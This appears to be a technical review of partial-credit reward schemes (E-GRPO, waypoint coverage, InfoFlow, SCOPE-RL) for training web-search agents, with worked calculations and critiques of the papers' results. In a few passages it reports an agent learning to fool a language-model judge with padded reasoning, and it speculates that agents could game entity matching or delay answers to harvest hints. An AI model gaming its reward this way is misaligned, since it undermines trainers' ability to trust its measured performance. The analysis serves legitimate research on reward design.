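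A wrong entity in the list does more harm when no rollout has found anything relevant. Suppose all eight rollouts answer a question incorrectly, and the question's list includes Switzerland by mistake. Only one rollout mentions Switzerland, as one of several countries the agent might check. The best count in the group is then 1, so that rollout gets the maximum partial credit and the rest get zero. GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as for the only correct answer in a group of eight. Making the partial credit smaller barely helps, because the standard deviation shrinks with it.

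How often this happens depends on the name. If each rollout has an independent 1% chance of mentioning an irrelevant entity, none of the eight will mention it 92% of the time. At 5%, that falls to 66%. Zhao and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for a name like *Tegetthoff* and doubtful for a country or a large city. The problem may be worse for Wikidata paths, because "part of" and "subclass of" are among the most frequent relations in Wu and colleagues' graphs and can lead to broad categories that an agent might mention for many reasons. Agents that write more also benefit more from chance mentions, because longer reasoning contains more names.

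Zhao and colleagues support their claim with reasoning but do not count accidental matches. A trainer could estimate that count by scoring each question's rollouts against the list from an unrelated question, since almost every match would then be accidental.

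## Scoring a rollout by the known entities it mentions

Once each question has a list of entities, a trainer can score a wrong answer by counting how many of them the agent wrote down along the way. Zhao and colleagues used this score in Entity-aware Group Relative Policy Optimization (E-GRPO), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. E-GRPO keeps GRPO's update and changes only the reward for wrong answers.

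### From mentions to a reward

E-GRPO starts from the normalized match rate described above, $\hat\gamma_i = k_i/k_{\max}$, which is the number of listed entities that rollout $i$ mentions divided by the highest number in its group. (If no rollout mentions a listed entity, the normalized rates are all 0.) The reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \alpha\,\hat\gamma_i & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout has a format or length error} \end{cases}$$

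with $\alpha = 0.3$ in the main experiments. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.3, and a correct answer earns 1 even if the agent never mentions a listed entity.

The *Revenant* question has two listed entities, the actor and *Titanic*. In an example group of four rollouts, one answers correctly, one mentions both entities but answers with the film's producer, and two mention neither. Partial credit changes the rewards from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 0.3, 0, 0, and the advantages change as follows.

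| Rollout | Advantage, outcome reward | Advantage, E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.73 | 1.65 |
| Wrong answer, both entities mentioned | −0.58 | −0.06 |
| Wrong answer, neither mentioned (two rollouts) | −0.58 | −0.80 |

Training now has almost no effect on the near-miss and discourages the two empty attempts more strongly. The change is larger when every rollout in the group is wrong. If four wrong rollouts mention two, one, zero and zero entities, their advantages are about 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, whereas outcome rewards would give all four an advantage of zero.

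Zhao and colleagues normalize the match rate because a common scale keeps the advantages stable from group to group. Normalizing changes the advantages only when a group contains a correct answer, because in an all-wrong group GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. In a mixed group, it keeps the reward for near-misses from shrinking when the entity list is long or noisy. For example, if a question has ten listed entities and the best rollout mentions two, a near-miss that mentions one earns 0.15 instead of 0.03.

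A rollout in the wrong format scores 0 and is included in the update as usual. Zhao and colleagues think this is fair because their models have already learned the format by imitating example rollouts. A rollout that exceeds its limit on text or tool calls also scores 0 and counts toward the group's mean and standard deviation, but the update skips its tokens. In early experiments, training on these overlong rollouts could make the policy collapse. Under this rule, an agent that finds every listed entity and then runs out of budget gets no partial credit.

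### What counts as a mention

An entity counts if its full name appears, character for character, in any of the agent's thoughts. Names in search results, web pages or the agent's own queries don't count.

Zhao and colleagues left out the retrieved text after comparing the two options on the same kind of rollouts. When they searched the whole record, many more wrong rollouts had high match rates. In the cases they examined, the matched name often came from a search result that the agent never used. For example, in both of the paper's rollouts for the polar-expedition question, the first search returned a snippet naming the *Tegetthoff*. Counting retrieved text would have given both agents credit for a third of the listed entities before they had written anything about it.

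*SPADER* (2026), a training method for questions with several answers, looks for the known entities in the snippets that the tools return rather than in the agent's thoughts. It credits each step only for entities that no earlier step had found. This makes sense when the aim is to reward a productive search. It also has an advantage over matching thoughts, because an agent can write any name in its thoughts but can't write the search results.

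Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for matching exact strings. Comparing strings takes almost no time, while a language model would have to read every long rollout. They also found in early tests that the agent learned to fool a language-model judge with padded reasoning. Their third reason, that the entities are short and unambiguous, is less convincing. The polar question's list includes "Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal", and an agent that writes "the Founder's Medal of the Royal Geographical Society" gets no credit for it. The successful agent first wrote about the medal in a form that doesn't match, and got credit only when it used the full phrase in its next thought.

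*SPADER* reduces this problem by ignoring case, punctuation, articles and extra spaces. It defends the remaining misses on the grounds that they lower rewards instead of inflating them, and that rollouts in a group often share them. The second argument is weaker for thoughts. Two agents that know the same fact may write it differently, and only one of them may match, whereas agents that retrieve the same page see the same wording. Training could then teach the agent to prefer the list's version of a name, even though this doesn't make it better at searching.

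Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy in which a language model wrote 5 to 10 variants of each entity's name, including abbreviations, paraphrases and alternative spellings, and the entity counted as matched if any variant appeared. The new match rate separated right from wrong answers better. More correct rollouts had a full match, and fewer wrong ones had a match rate of zero.

But the better measure hardly changed the trained agent's scores. When they retrained their 30-billion-parameter model with the variants, its BrowseComp score stayed at 12.9%, and its scores on three other tests rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The largest gain, on a set of 103 questions with three attempts at each, amounts to two attempts out of 309. Either the missed names had little effect on training, or the tests were too noisy to detect the improvement.

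### The polar question, scored

The successful rollout on the polar question came from a model trained with E-GRPO and mentions all three listed entities. The failed rollout came from a model trained with plain GRPO, so the two were never in the same group, but we can still use the formula to compare them.

The failed agent made five tool calls. It searched for the ship and the scientific initiative, then visited the expedition's Wikipedia page, which listed Julius von Payer and Karl Weyprecht as leaders. It then searched for both men's honors, visited Payer's page, and opened a list of the society's gold medalists. The list showed an award to Payer in 1875, and the agent answered "Julius von Payer".

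Its thoughts contain *Tegetthoff* several times and the full name of the Founder's Medal once, but never the International Polar Year. The match rate is 2/3. Beside a rollout that mentions all three entities, its reward would be

$$0.3 \times \frac{2/3}{3/3} = 0.2$$

If no other rollout in the group mentioned more than two, it would get the maximum of 0.3.

Half of that 0.2 comes from the agent's guess about the Founder's Medal. The agent later concluded that Payer, its candidate, had won the Patron's Medal instead, so it would earn 0.1 for naming a medal it decided he had not won. A mention shows that the agent thought of a name, but the agent may not know where that name fits.

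The missing entity was also the most important one. Both men led the expedition on the *Tegetthoff* and received a medal from the society, so only the proposal for the International Polar Year could distinguish them. Yet the match rate gives it the same weight as the ship, which had appeared in the first search.

In the successful rollout, the agent was already focusing on Weyprecht by its third thought. The only listed name it had written by then was "Tegetthoff", which referred to the admiral and not the ship. The other two names appeared in its fourth thought, as things to confirm about Weyprecht. Most of the rollout's match rate therefore came from checking a candidate the agent already had, rather than from finding him.

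### E-GRPO against plain GRPO

To test the method, Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of agents that differed only in the reward. They first trained two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, to imitate 11,000 example rollouts. They then ran reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and about 80 updates. They trained the smaller model twice, once with a local search engine over Wikipedia and once on the live web, and the larger model only on the live web. A 72-billion-parameter model graded the answers.

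Seven of the 11 benchmarks are ordinary question-answering sets, some with single-step questions. On these, the 7B model trained on local Wikipedia averaged 61.4% with GRPO and 64.2% with E-GRPO. When the same models searched the live web, the averages were 66.2% and 67.8%. On PopQA, a single-step set, E-GRPO scored slightly lower than GRPO when searching local Wikipedia (50.2% against 50.4%).

The other four benchmarks, which need longer searches, are GAIA (varied questions for a general assistant), BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH (its Chinese counterpart) and xbench-DeepSearch. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy in percent.

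| Benchmark | 7B, GRPO | 7B, E-GRPO | 30B, GRPO | 30B, E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 33.0 | 36.9 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| BrowseComp | 6.3 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5 | 18.1 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

E-GRPO is ahead in all eight comparisons, by an average of 2.2 points for the 7B model and 0.9 for the 30B model. The abstract calls the improvement consistent and significant, but "significant" seems too strong for the 30B model. On BrowseComp, that model's gain is 0.6 points. With three attempts at each of the 1,266 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points if the attempts were independent. The 7B model gains 3.0 points on BrowseComp, with a standard error of about 0.6 under the same assumption. That gain would be hard to attribute to chance in answering even if all three attempts at a question always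 had the same result.

Those calculations leave out the variation between training runs, which can be considerable in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. They did train the 30B model with entity rewards three times, which is the closest they come to a repeat, using the standard version, the name variants, and a weight that shrinks during training. All three beat the GRPO model on all four benchmarks, so a single lucky run is a less likely explanation. But all three were compared with the same GRPO run, so an unlucky GRPO run would make them all look good.

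The gains are often larger when the agent gets three attempts and needs only one correct answer. On GAIA, the 7B model's three-attempt score rose from 44.7% to 51.5%, while GRPO had produced no improvement over imitation alone. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to more varied attempts, because outcome rewards refine strategies that already work, while partial credit also preserves promising but incomplete ones. The scores only partly support this explanation. On BrowseComp, the 30B model's three-attempt score rose by 11% in relative terms and its single-attempt score by 5%, as the explanation predicts. But the 7B model's three-attempt score rose by 38%, less than the 48% rise in its single-attempt score. Measuring directly how much the searches differed would give more convincing evidence.

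The smaller model may have gained more because it had more all-wrong groups. In the training curves, the 30B model's accuracy on its training questions is between about 45% and 65%. If every question were equally hard, fewer than 1% of its groups would be all wrong. The true share is higher because failures cluster on harder questions, but much of the effect on the 30B model probably came from ranking wrong rollouts in groups that also had a correct one.

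E-GRPO also used fewer tool calls while training the 30B model. When Zhao and colleagues extended training from 80 to 120 updates, it still used fewer calls and remained more accurate. They suggest that rewarding key entities steers the agent toward more direct steps. The saving is modest, since both methods averaged roughly 11 to 13 calls per rollout over the first 80 updates.

They also read failed rollouts and describe three recurring problems besides factual errors. In the first, the agent looks something up for a stated purpose and then loses track of that purpose. For example, it opens a page about the Teatro Farnese to learn about the theater's architecture, finds a useful fact, and then starts reasoning about La Scala. They think E-GRPO reduces this problem because earning credit for entities in its thoughts gives the agent a reason to carry them forward. E-GRPO doesn't seem to help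 with the other two, in which the agent chases a minor detail until it runs out of room, or sends several near-identical queries and loses the useful result among the rest. They don't give counts for any of these problems, so the claimed reduction is based on their impression of individual cases.

### How much the entities should be worth

The weight $\alpha$ sets the reward for a perfect match relative to the reward for a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues trained the 7B web agent with four values of $\alpha$. The scores below are again single-attempt accuracy in percent.

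| Benchmark | α = 0 (GRPO) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 33.0 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| BrowseComp | 6.3 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5 | 17.9 | 18.1 | 15.1 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 38.3 |

All four benchmarks peak at 0.3. At 0.5, two of them are 2.4 points below plain GRPO, one is level with it, and only GAIA is still ahead. Zhao and colleagues think that too large a bonus distracts the model from getting the answer right. The arithmetic of the *Revenant* group fits this explanation. The near-miss there has an advantage of −0.06 at a weight of 0.3 and +0.30 at a weight of 0.5, so the higher weight reinforces the whole rollout, including its wrong answer, even though a correct rollout is available. (In groups with more complete failures, this can already happen at 0.3.)

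The agreement among the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because each column comes from a single trained model. If training at 0.5 happened to go badly, all four of that model's scores would be lower. The paper also doesn't mention a separate set of questions for choosing the weight. If its authors picked 0.3 from these scores, the main results for the 7B model are slightly too high.

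One compromise is to reward entity matches early, while correct answers are scarce, and then phase the bonus out. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the 30B model, lowering $\alpha$ steadily from 0.3 to 0 over the first 60 of 80 updates. On every benchmark, the resulting model scored within 0.6 points of the one trained with a fixed weight, slightly lower on three and slightly higher on one. Keeping the bonus late in training therefore neither visibly helped nor visibly hurt, though they suggest that a longer training run might show a difference.

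### The same reward in self-play

Wu and colleagues use almost the same reward in self-play, where one model both writes and answers the questions. As Proposer, the model writes a question from a path through Wikidata. As Solver, it makes five attempts to answer it. The Proposer's reward is higher when more attempts fail, and filters remove invalid questions. The questions therefore tend to get harder as the Solver improves, leaving more wrong answers to rank with partial credit.

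They call the listed entities waypoints and the score a Waypoint Coverage Reward:

$$R_i = c_i + \alpha\,(1 - c_i)\,z_i\,\tilde g_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $z_i$ is 1 if the rollout follows the required format, and $\tilde g_i$ is the share of waypoints mentioned in the thoughts, divided by the best share in the group. The weight is again 0.3. Apart from the rule for overlong rollouts, this is E-GRPO's formula. Wu and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including E-GRPO, need extra processing to produce a reward, while theirs reuses the construction path directly. This distinction is hard to see, since E-GRPO's entity lists also come directly from constructing the questions.

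In one of their examples, the question is which organization keeps archival material on a physician-naturalist who joined an early American expedition to the Red and Ouachita Rivers. The waypoints are Annis Field Dunbar, William Dunbar, the Dunbar and Hunter Expedition, and George Hunter. The correct answer is the American Philosophical Society. The Solver mentioned all the waypoints except Annis Field Dunbar, but answered with the National Anthropological Archives. If another rollout in the group mentioned all four, this one would receive a reward of $0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.225$.

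That score is too low for this rollout, because the question never refers to Annis Field Dunbar. The agent had found everyone and everything the question describes. Normalization helps if no rollout mentions her, because the best count in the group is then three and the Solver gets the full 0.3.

The example also shows that a single score for the whole rollout doesn't separate productive searches from unproductive ones. The agent had mentioned all three waypoints after two searches. It then made five more searches for Hunter's papers, which got it no closer to the right archive. Since all tokens in the rollout share one advantage, those five searches get the same credit as the first two.

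Wu and colleagues' full method had a higher average score than standard self-play in all nine model configurations. The largest gains, such as a rise from 44.9% to 49.4% for a 7-billion-parameter base model, combine two changes, because the Wikidata paths also improve the questions. Wu and colleagues separated the two with repeated runs on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Standard self-play averaged 54.9% over seven benchmarks. Writing the questions from paths raised this to 55.2%, and adding the waypoint reward raised it to 56.1%. The reward itself therefore added 0.9 points. This gain is small but probably real, because the standard deviations between runs were only 0.1 to 0.2.

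The source of the gain is less clear. About half of it comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 multi-step questions, where the score rose from 62.0% to 65.2%. Wu and colleagues see the larger gains on multi-step questions as a sign that the reward works as intended, since longer chains have more waypoints. But they also ran the comparison without their usual ordering of the training data, which starts with the largest graphs. The average gain was almost the same, at 0.8 points, so it seems dependable. However, the Bamboogle score fell by 1.6 points while scores on other multi-step sets rose, so the pattern across individual benchmarks doesn't seem dependable.

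Zhao and colleagues' E-GRPO agent made fewer tool calls than its GRPO counterpart, while Wu and colleagues' agent searched more, averaging 5.1 search turns by the end of training against 3.5 with standard self-play. The agents' different starting points may explain this. Wu and colleagues' model began at 1.4 turns, too few to follow most chains, so it had to search more to find more entities. Zhao and colleagues' agent already made a dozen calls and could find the same entities with fewer unnecessary ones. The 5.1 figure comes from Wu and colleagues' full method, which also improved the questions, so better questions may also have contributed to the longer searches.

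The choice of weight mattered less in self-play. Wu and colleagues tried weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to search. A weight of 0.3 did best, but the average scores differed by at most 0.3 points, and they saw no drop at 0.5 comparable to E-GRPO's. One possible reason is that their benchmarks are much easier than BrowseComp, and an agent that answers more questions correctly produces fewer wrong rollouts for the weight to affect. Part of E-GRPO's drop may also have been due to a bad run.

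The reward was cheap to compute. It added about 31 milliseconds to each search turn, or 15%, and needed no extra model calls.

### How closely matching tracks correct answers

Both rewards are based on the assumption that an agent which mentions more of the listed entities is closer to the answer. Zhao and colleagues call the link between matching and correctness "strong", while Wu and colleagues call it "modest". Some of this disagreement comes from how they measured the link.

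Zhao and colleagues ran an existing 7-billion-parameter agent eight times on each of a sample of synthetic questions. For each question, they compared the average match rate of the correct rollouts with that of the wrong ones. The correct rollouts had the higher average on 1,939 questions and the lower average on 487, so they scored higher on 80% of the questions without a tie. Wu and colleagues' figure of 0.16 is instead a rank correlation across individual rollouts, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

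The two results are closer than the adjectives suggest. Averaging over several rollouts removes much of the noise in individual ones, so even a weak link can point the right way on most questions. Suppose match rates are roughly normally distributed among the rollouts for a question, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If the correlation for individual rollouts is $r$ and each question has $G$ rollouts, correct rollouts will have the higher average on a share of questions equal to

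$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{G}\; r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight rollouts, a share of 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. A correlation of 0.16 would give a share of about 68%. Match rates take only a few values, so this is a rough conversion, but on either team's data the match rate is a weak guide to whether a single rollout is right.

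The rest of the difference could come from how the questions are written. SailorFog-QA's builder writes each question around the listed entities, while a Wikidata path can include people the question never mentions, such as Annis Field Dunbar. Such names add noise to the match rate and weaken the correlation.

The agent's skill also seems to matter. In Wu and colleagues' run, the correlation became positive only as the Solver improved. A weak agent may find the right names without being able to connect them. This is a problem for partial credit, because weak agents have the most all-wrong groups and so need the extra signal most. Zhao and colleagues may have avoided it by starting reinforcement learning only after their models had imitated thousands of examples.

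Other evidence for the link is weaker. Zhao and colleagues note that match rate and accuracy rise together over training, but so would almost any two measures of a learning agent's skill. In the same plot, the average match rate stays between roughly 30% and 50% while accuracy climbs to about 65%. Many correct rollouts must therefore have left out listed entities, either because the agent took another route or because it wrote the names differently.

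Partial credit ranks wrong answers against each other, but these comparisons are between right and wrong answers, so they don't directly test the assumption behind the reward. Some of the association also arises because the agent finds a candidate first and then mentions the entities while checking him, as in the Weyprecht rollout. Zhao and colleagues' comparison also excludes all-wrong groups, which have no correct rollouts to compare. A better test would restart the agent partway through failed rollouts with high and low match rates and count how often it then reached the right answer.

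## Scoring a rollout by weighted sub-goals

E-GRPO gives every listed entity the same credit, even when one matters far more than the rest. InfoFlow, a training system that Luo and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tries to fix this by giving each intermediate entity a weight. Unlike E-GRPO, it also gives the bonus to correct rollouts as well as wrong ones.

### Setting the weights

InfoFlow trains on questions from InfoSeek (*Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, 2025). Luo and colleagues gave each question's tree of facts to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to choose sub-goals and assign them weights that sum to one.

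The prompt asks for the two to four most critical entities and tells Gemini to leave out trivial confirming facts. A pivotal entity, usually one step below the answer, should get a weight between 0.6 and 0.8. A supporting entity should get between 0.2 and 0.4. (The paper also says that every internal node of the tree becomes a sub-goal, which can't hold for trees with more than four of them if Gemini follows the prompt.)

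These ranges tightly limit the weights Gemini can assign. The weights of two pivotal entities would add up to at least 1.2, so a question can have only one. If it has one pivotal and two supporting entities, the weights must be exactly 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With a third supporting entity, the weights can't sum to one.

Gemini doesn't always keep to the ranges. For the Sing Sing question, it gave Owen Tudor and Tudor Minstrel weights of 0.5 each, which is outside both the pivotal and supporting ranges. The weighting step didn't catch the mistake of including Tudor Minstrel, a horse the question never describes, so half of the partial credit depends on it.

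With weights $s_1, \dots, s_M$, and $z_i = 1$ if the agent solves sub-goal $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{final}} + 0.3\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i z_i$$

The sum is at most one, so the bonus is at most 0.3, the same maximum as in E-GRPO's main experiments. InfoFlow adds the bonus unchanged, whereas E-GRPO first divides it by the best match rate in the group.

The reward depends on what counts as solving a sub-goal. InfoFlow's appendix includes the prompts for setting the weights, writing hints and condensing search results, but no prompt for judging sub-goals. Each sub-goal is just a name, such as "Stan Kenton", so a program could check for it by string matching, as E-GRPO does. In that case, InfoFlow would share E-GRPO's problems with guessed names and alternative wordings.

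### A question with three sub-goals

One InfoSeek question asks for a literary genre described as a "novel-with-a-secret". The novelist who defined the genre had Charles Dickens as a mentor and wrote a novel that draws on the legendary origins of the Hope Diamond. The answer is the sensation novel. The sub-goals, with their weights, are Wilkie Collins (0.6), Charles Dickens (0.2) and *The Moonstone* (0.2).

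Suppose a sub-goal counts as solved once its name appears in the agent's reasoning, and the agent produces four rollouts. The first works from the diamond to *The Moonstone*, then to Collins and the genre. The second mentions Dickens, recognizes the phrase "novel-with-a-secret" and answers from memory. The third finds both the book and its author but answers "detective novel", a natural mistake because *The Moonstone* is a famous early example. The fourth gets no further than Dickens and answers "social novel".

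| Rollout | InfoFlow reward | E-GRPO reward | InfoFlow advantage | E-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all three names | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| Correct, Dickens only | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Wrong, all three names | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Wrong, Dickens only | 0.06 | 0.10 | −1.21 | −1.23 |

The two methods score the wrong rollouts almost identically here. The weights would matter more for a rollout that found *The Moonstone* but not Collins, since InfoFlow would give it 0.12 and E-GRPO 0.20. The lower score isn't obviously better, because the hard part of this question is probably getting from the diamond to the book, and any page about the book names its author. Gemini's weights reflect how close an entity is to the answer at least as much as how hard it is to find.

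The fourth rollout earns 0.06 for a name that is already in the question. *STAMP* (2026), another training method for search agents, avoids this by excluding from its targets any entity named in the question. If InfoFlow did the same and rescaled the remaining weights, Collins would be worth 0.75 and *The Moonstone* 0.25, and the fourth rollout would earn nothing.

### Paying the bonus to correct rollouts

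The larger difference in the table is in how the two methods score the correct rollouts. E-GRPO gives both the same reward, while InfoFlow gives more to the one that worked through the chain. This partly solves the problem of lucky answers, since a guess now gets a smaller reward than a search that found the supporting facts. InfoFlow can also learn from groups in which every answer is correct, whereas E-GRPO gives every rollout in such a group a reward of 1, which makes all the advantages zero.

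But the bonus can also punish a good search. Take the Sing Sing question again, and suppose all eight rollouts answer it correctly. Seven name both ancestors. The eighth looks up the leading British two-year-old of 1959, finds the horse directly and checks its height and color. The seven earn 1.3 and the eighth earns 1.0. The mean is 1.2625 and the standard deviation is 0.099, so the eighth rollout's advantage is

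$$\frac{1.0 - 1.2625}{0.099} \approx -2.65$$

That is the most negative advantage possible in a group of eight. Training would strongly discourage the shortest correct search, and a smaller bonus wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink with it. One remedy would be to give correct rollouts the bonus only in groups that also contain wrong ones, where the larger gap between right and wrong answers would limit the bonus's effect.

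Whether the bonus does more good than harm depends on how often the recorded route is the only reasonable one. It discourages guessing if most correct rollouts that miss the sub-goals are guesses, but it discourages efficient searching if most of them took another valid route. In Zhao and colleagues' training curves, average match rates stayed well below accuracy, so correct rollouts that skip listed entities seem to be common, at least on their questions.

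Giving the sub-goal bonus to every rollout, including correct ones, has an advantage when the agent is deciding how to finish. Once the agent has found every sub-goal, a correct answer adds 1.0 to its reward under InfoFlow but only 0.7 under E-GRPO, which replaces the bonus with the full reward. This difference changes how likely the agent must be to answer correctly before it should risk its partial credit by answering.

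### Reward density

Luo and colleagues present the sub-goal reward as one of three ways to raise reward density, which is the total reward divided by the total length of the rollouts. Sub-goals increase the total reward by giving credit for progress that would otherwise receive none. Hints are meant to increase it by turning failures into successes. A second agent condenses the search results, which mainly reduces the length of the rollouts.

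Density helps explain why long failed searches are inefficient, but it is a poor measure of how much an agent can learn. In the example above, the four outcome rewards add up to 2 and the four InfoFlow rewards to 2.72, so density rises by 36% even though the agents did the same things. Adding 0.5 to every rollout's reward would raise density further, but the agents would learn nothing more, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

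GRPO can learn from a group of rollouts only if their rewards differ. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models on mathematics, measures the share of questions whose rollouts don't all receive the same reward, which the constant bonus doesn't affect. This measure doesn't show whether the differences reward the right behavior, since a list of irrelevant entities would also produce them.

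### Hints for stalled searches

If an agent has searched for five of the ten turns allowed during training without answering, InfoFlow inserts a prepared query and its results into the rollout. For the Sing Sing question, one such query is "1941 Epsom Derby winner". The agent can then continue from the results of a productive search it might never have tried.

Gemini writes the hints from the same trees, in the same call that sets the weights. The prompt calls for one or two queries per question, although two of the paper's three examples have three. Each query should target one entity and must not name it, but it can still reveal the answer to another sub-goal. For example, one hint for the genre question is "novelist mentored by Charles Dickens who wrote The Moonstone". It leaves out Collins's name but includes the book's title, which the agent was supposed to identify from the diamond.

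The hint could distort the partial credit. Under string matching, an agent that repeats the hint in its notes would get credit for two of the three names, a bonus of 0.12, without having found either. A rollout that committed to a wrong answer on the third turn would never receive the hint, so it would tend to score lower than one that went without an answer until the fifth, and the agent could learn to delay answering until the hint arrives. A simple fix would be to exclude any name that appears in a rollout's hint from that rollout's bonus.

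### A second agent to condense the results

The third part of InfoFlow splits the work between two models. The researcher reasons and writes the queries, while the refiner reads the retrieved documents and returns a short synthesis so that the researcher never has to read them in full.

The refiner shortens text and can also help guide the search. Its prompt includes the original question and the current query, with an instruction not to answer either. If the documents are insufficient, it should say so, and it may suggest new directions and rewritten queries.

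To test the refiner, Luo and colleagues changed only that component and kept Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, as the researcher. They used InfoSeek-Eval, a set of 300 human-checked questions of the same kind as the training questions.

| Refiner | Accuracy (%) | Searches per question | Tokens read by the researcher | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 1.93 | 2,372 | 12.2 |
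| 3 billion parameters | 13.4 | 3.07 | 1,310 | 10.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 17.2 | 2.83 | 1,071 | 10.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 18.8 | 3.01 | 1,260 | 11.3 |

Even a refiner of the same size as the researcher raises accuracy by 5 points, so the benefit doesn't come only from adding a stronger model. (The accuracy without a refiner is given as 7.4% in the paper's text, which would make the gain slightly larger.) Researchers with a refiner also search about 50% more, which may be because shorter notes leave them more room to continue or because they follow the refiner's suggestions.

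The size of the improvement in density depends on whether you measure tokens or time. Without a refiner, the researcher reads about 28,000 tokens per correct answer. With the 7-billion-parameter refiner, it reads about 6,200, an improvement of 4.5 times, but this count excludes the tokens the refiner reads. The time per correct answer falls from about 145 minutes to 61, an improvement of 2.4 times.

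### What each part contributes

To test each part's effect, Luo and colleagues removed one part at a time from the full 7-billion-parameter system. They also tested the system without the fine-tuning on example searches that both the researcher and the refiner had received before reinforcement learning. The scores are accuracy in percent, and the first column averages seven ordinary question-answering sets.

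| Configuration | Seven QA sets | BrowseComp-Plus | InfoSeek-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full InfoFlow | 46.2 | 23.2 | 47.8 |
| Without the sub-goal reward | 44.9 | 21.4 | 44.5 |
| Without hints | 45.8 | 20.1 | 42.1 |
| Without the initial fine-tuning | 38.4 | 10.2 | 32.5 |

The initial fine-tuning matters most. Removing it lowers the BrowseComp-Plus score by 13.0 points, compared with 1.8 for removing the sub-goal reward and 3.1 for removing the hints. Luo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from scratch doesn't work for these questions because successes are too rare. If so, the sub-goal reward did little to solve the problem of rare successes, which it was designed for, since the system without fine-tuning still used that reward. Partial credit can rank failed searches, but this doesn't help an agent much when its failed searches hardly differ.

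The sub-goal reward contributes so little that chance could explain the difference. The 1.8-point difference on BrowseComp-Plus is 15 of 830 questions, and the 3.3-point difference on InfoSeek-Eval is 10 questions. If the two systems' results were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 2.0 and 4.1 points. The true errors are probably somewhat smaller because both systems answered the same questions, but the ablation includes only one score per configuration, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

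The drop on the ordinary sets looks more solid because most of them are large, although Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, counts for a seventh of their average. Chance on Bamboogle alone could move that average by almost a point. The score falls in all three columns, which is weak evidence that the drop is real, but I wouldn't count them as three independent confirmations because an unlucky training run would lower all three.

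The hints appear to help more than the sub-goal reward on the two hard tests and less on the easy sets, where few searches would run for five turns. On BrowseComp-Plus the difference between the two is only 11 questions. The two parts also interact, since Luo and colleagues observed that hints raised both the sub-goal reward and the final reward during training. Each ablation leaves the other part in place, so none tests the sub-goal reward on an agent that gets no hints. The ablations weakly support the sub-goal reward as a whole, but they don't test its two distinctive choices, because no version uses equal weights or gives the bonus only to wrong rollouts.

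The absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest. With BM25, a keyword search engine, InfoFlow scored 23.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 19.0% and far behind GPT-5 at 55.9%. GPT-5 made 23.2 searches per question and InfoFlow made 7.9. InfoFlow's score rose from 11.2% with four turns to 22.8% with sixteen, although its training rollouts stopped at ten.

### Showing the agent its sub-goals

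InfoFlow uses the list of sub-goals only to compute the reward. The agent never sees the list, so it has to work out for itself that it needs a book and then an author. For hard math problems, SCOPE-RL instead shows the model an ordered series of sub-questions before the main problem and hides only their answers.

A teacher model writes the sub-questions in advance, about four per problem, so that each builds on earlier ones. During training, the model first makes eight attempts at the original problem. If fewer than half succeed, it makes eight new attempts with the sub-questions in the prompt, and these replace the first eight in the update. The model has to put each answer in a labeled slot so that a program can check it.

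The reward counts only the unbroken run of correct answers from the start. If there are $m$ sub-questions and the first $L$ are all correct, with the next one wrong or no more left, the reward is

$$R = 0.5\,\frac{L}{m} + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[L = m \text{ and the main answer is correct}]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers the first, second and fourth of four sub-questions correctly but misses the third. It earns 0.25, and the fourth answer adds nothing. A correct main answer wouldn't add anything either. This is much stricter than InfoFlow and E-GRPO, which both give any correct final answer at least 1.

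Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,400 problems and measured the effect of seeing the sub-questions separately from the effect of rewarding them. The scores are averages over four tests of mathematics and science.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, original problems | 55.8 |
| Sub-questions shown, reward for the main answer only | 57.6 |
| Sub-questions shown, separate credit for each | 60.2 |
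| Sub-questions shown, credit for the correct prefix | 65.9 |

Showing the sub-questions adds 1.8 points, separate credit adds another 2.6, and the prefix rule adds another 5.7. The exact size of each gain is uncertain because two of the four tests have only 30 problems each. The method also generates up to twice as many attempts per hard problem as plain GRPO, although it uses the same number in each update. Still, the total gain is large, and training on a second set of problems produced a similar gain, from 53.6% to 62.4%.

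The model doesn't get sub-questions in the tests, so it must learn to solve problems without them. This may be why it matters to show them selectively during training. When Liu and colleagues added sub-questions to every training problem, including those the model could already solve, average accuracy was only 58.5%.

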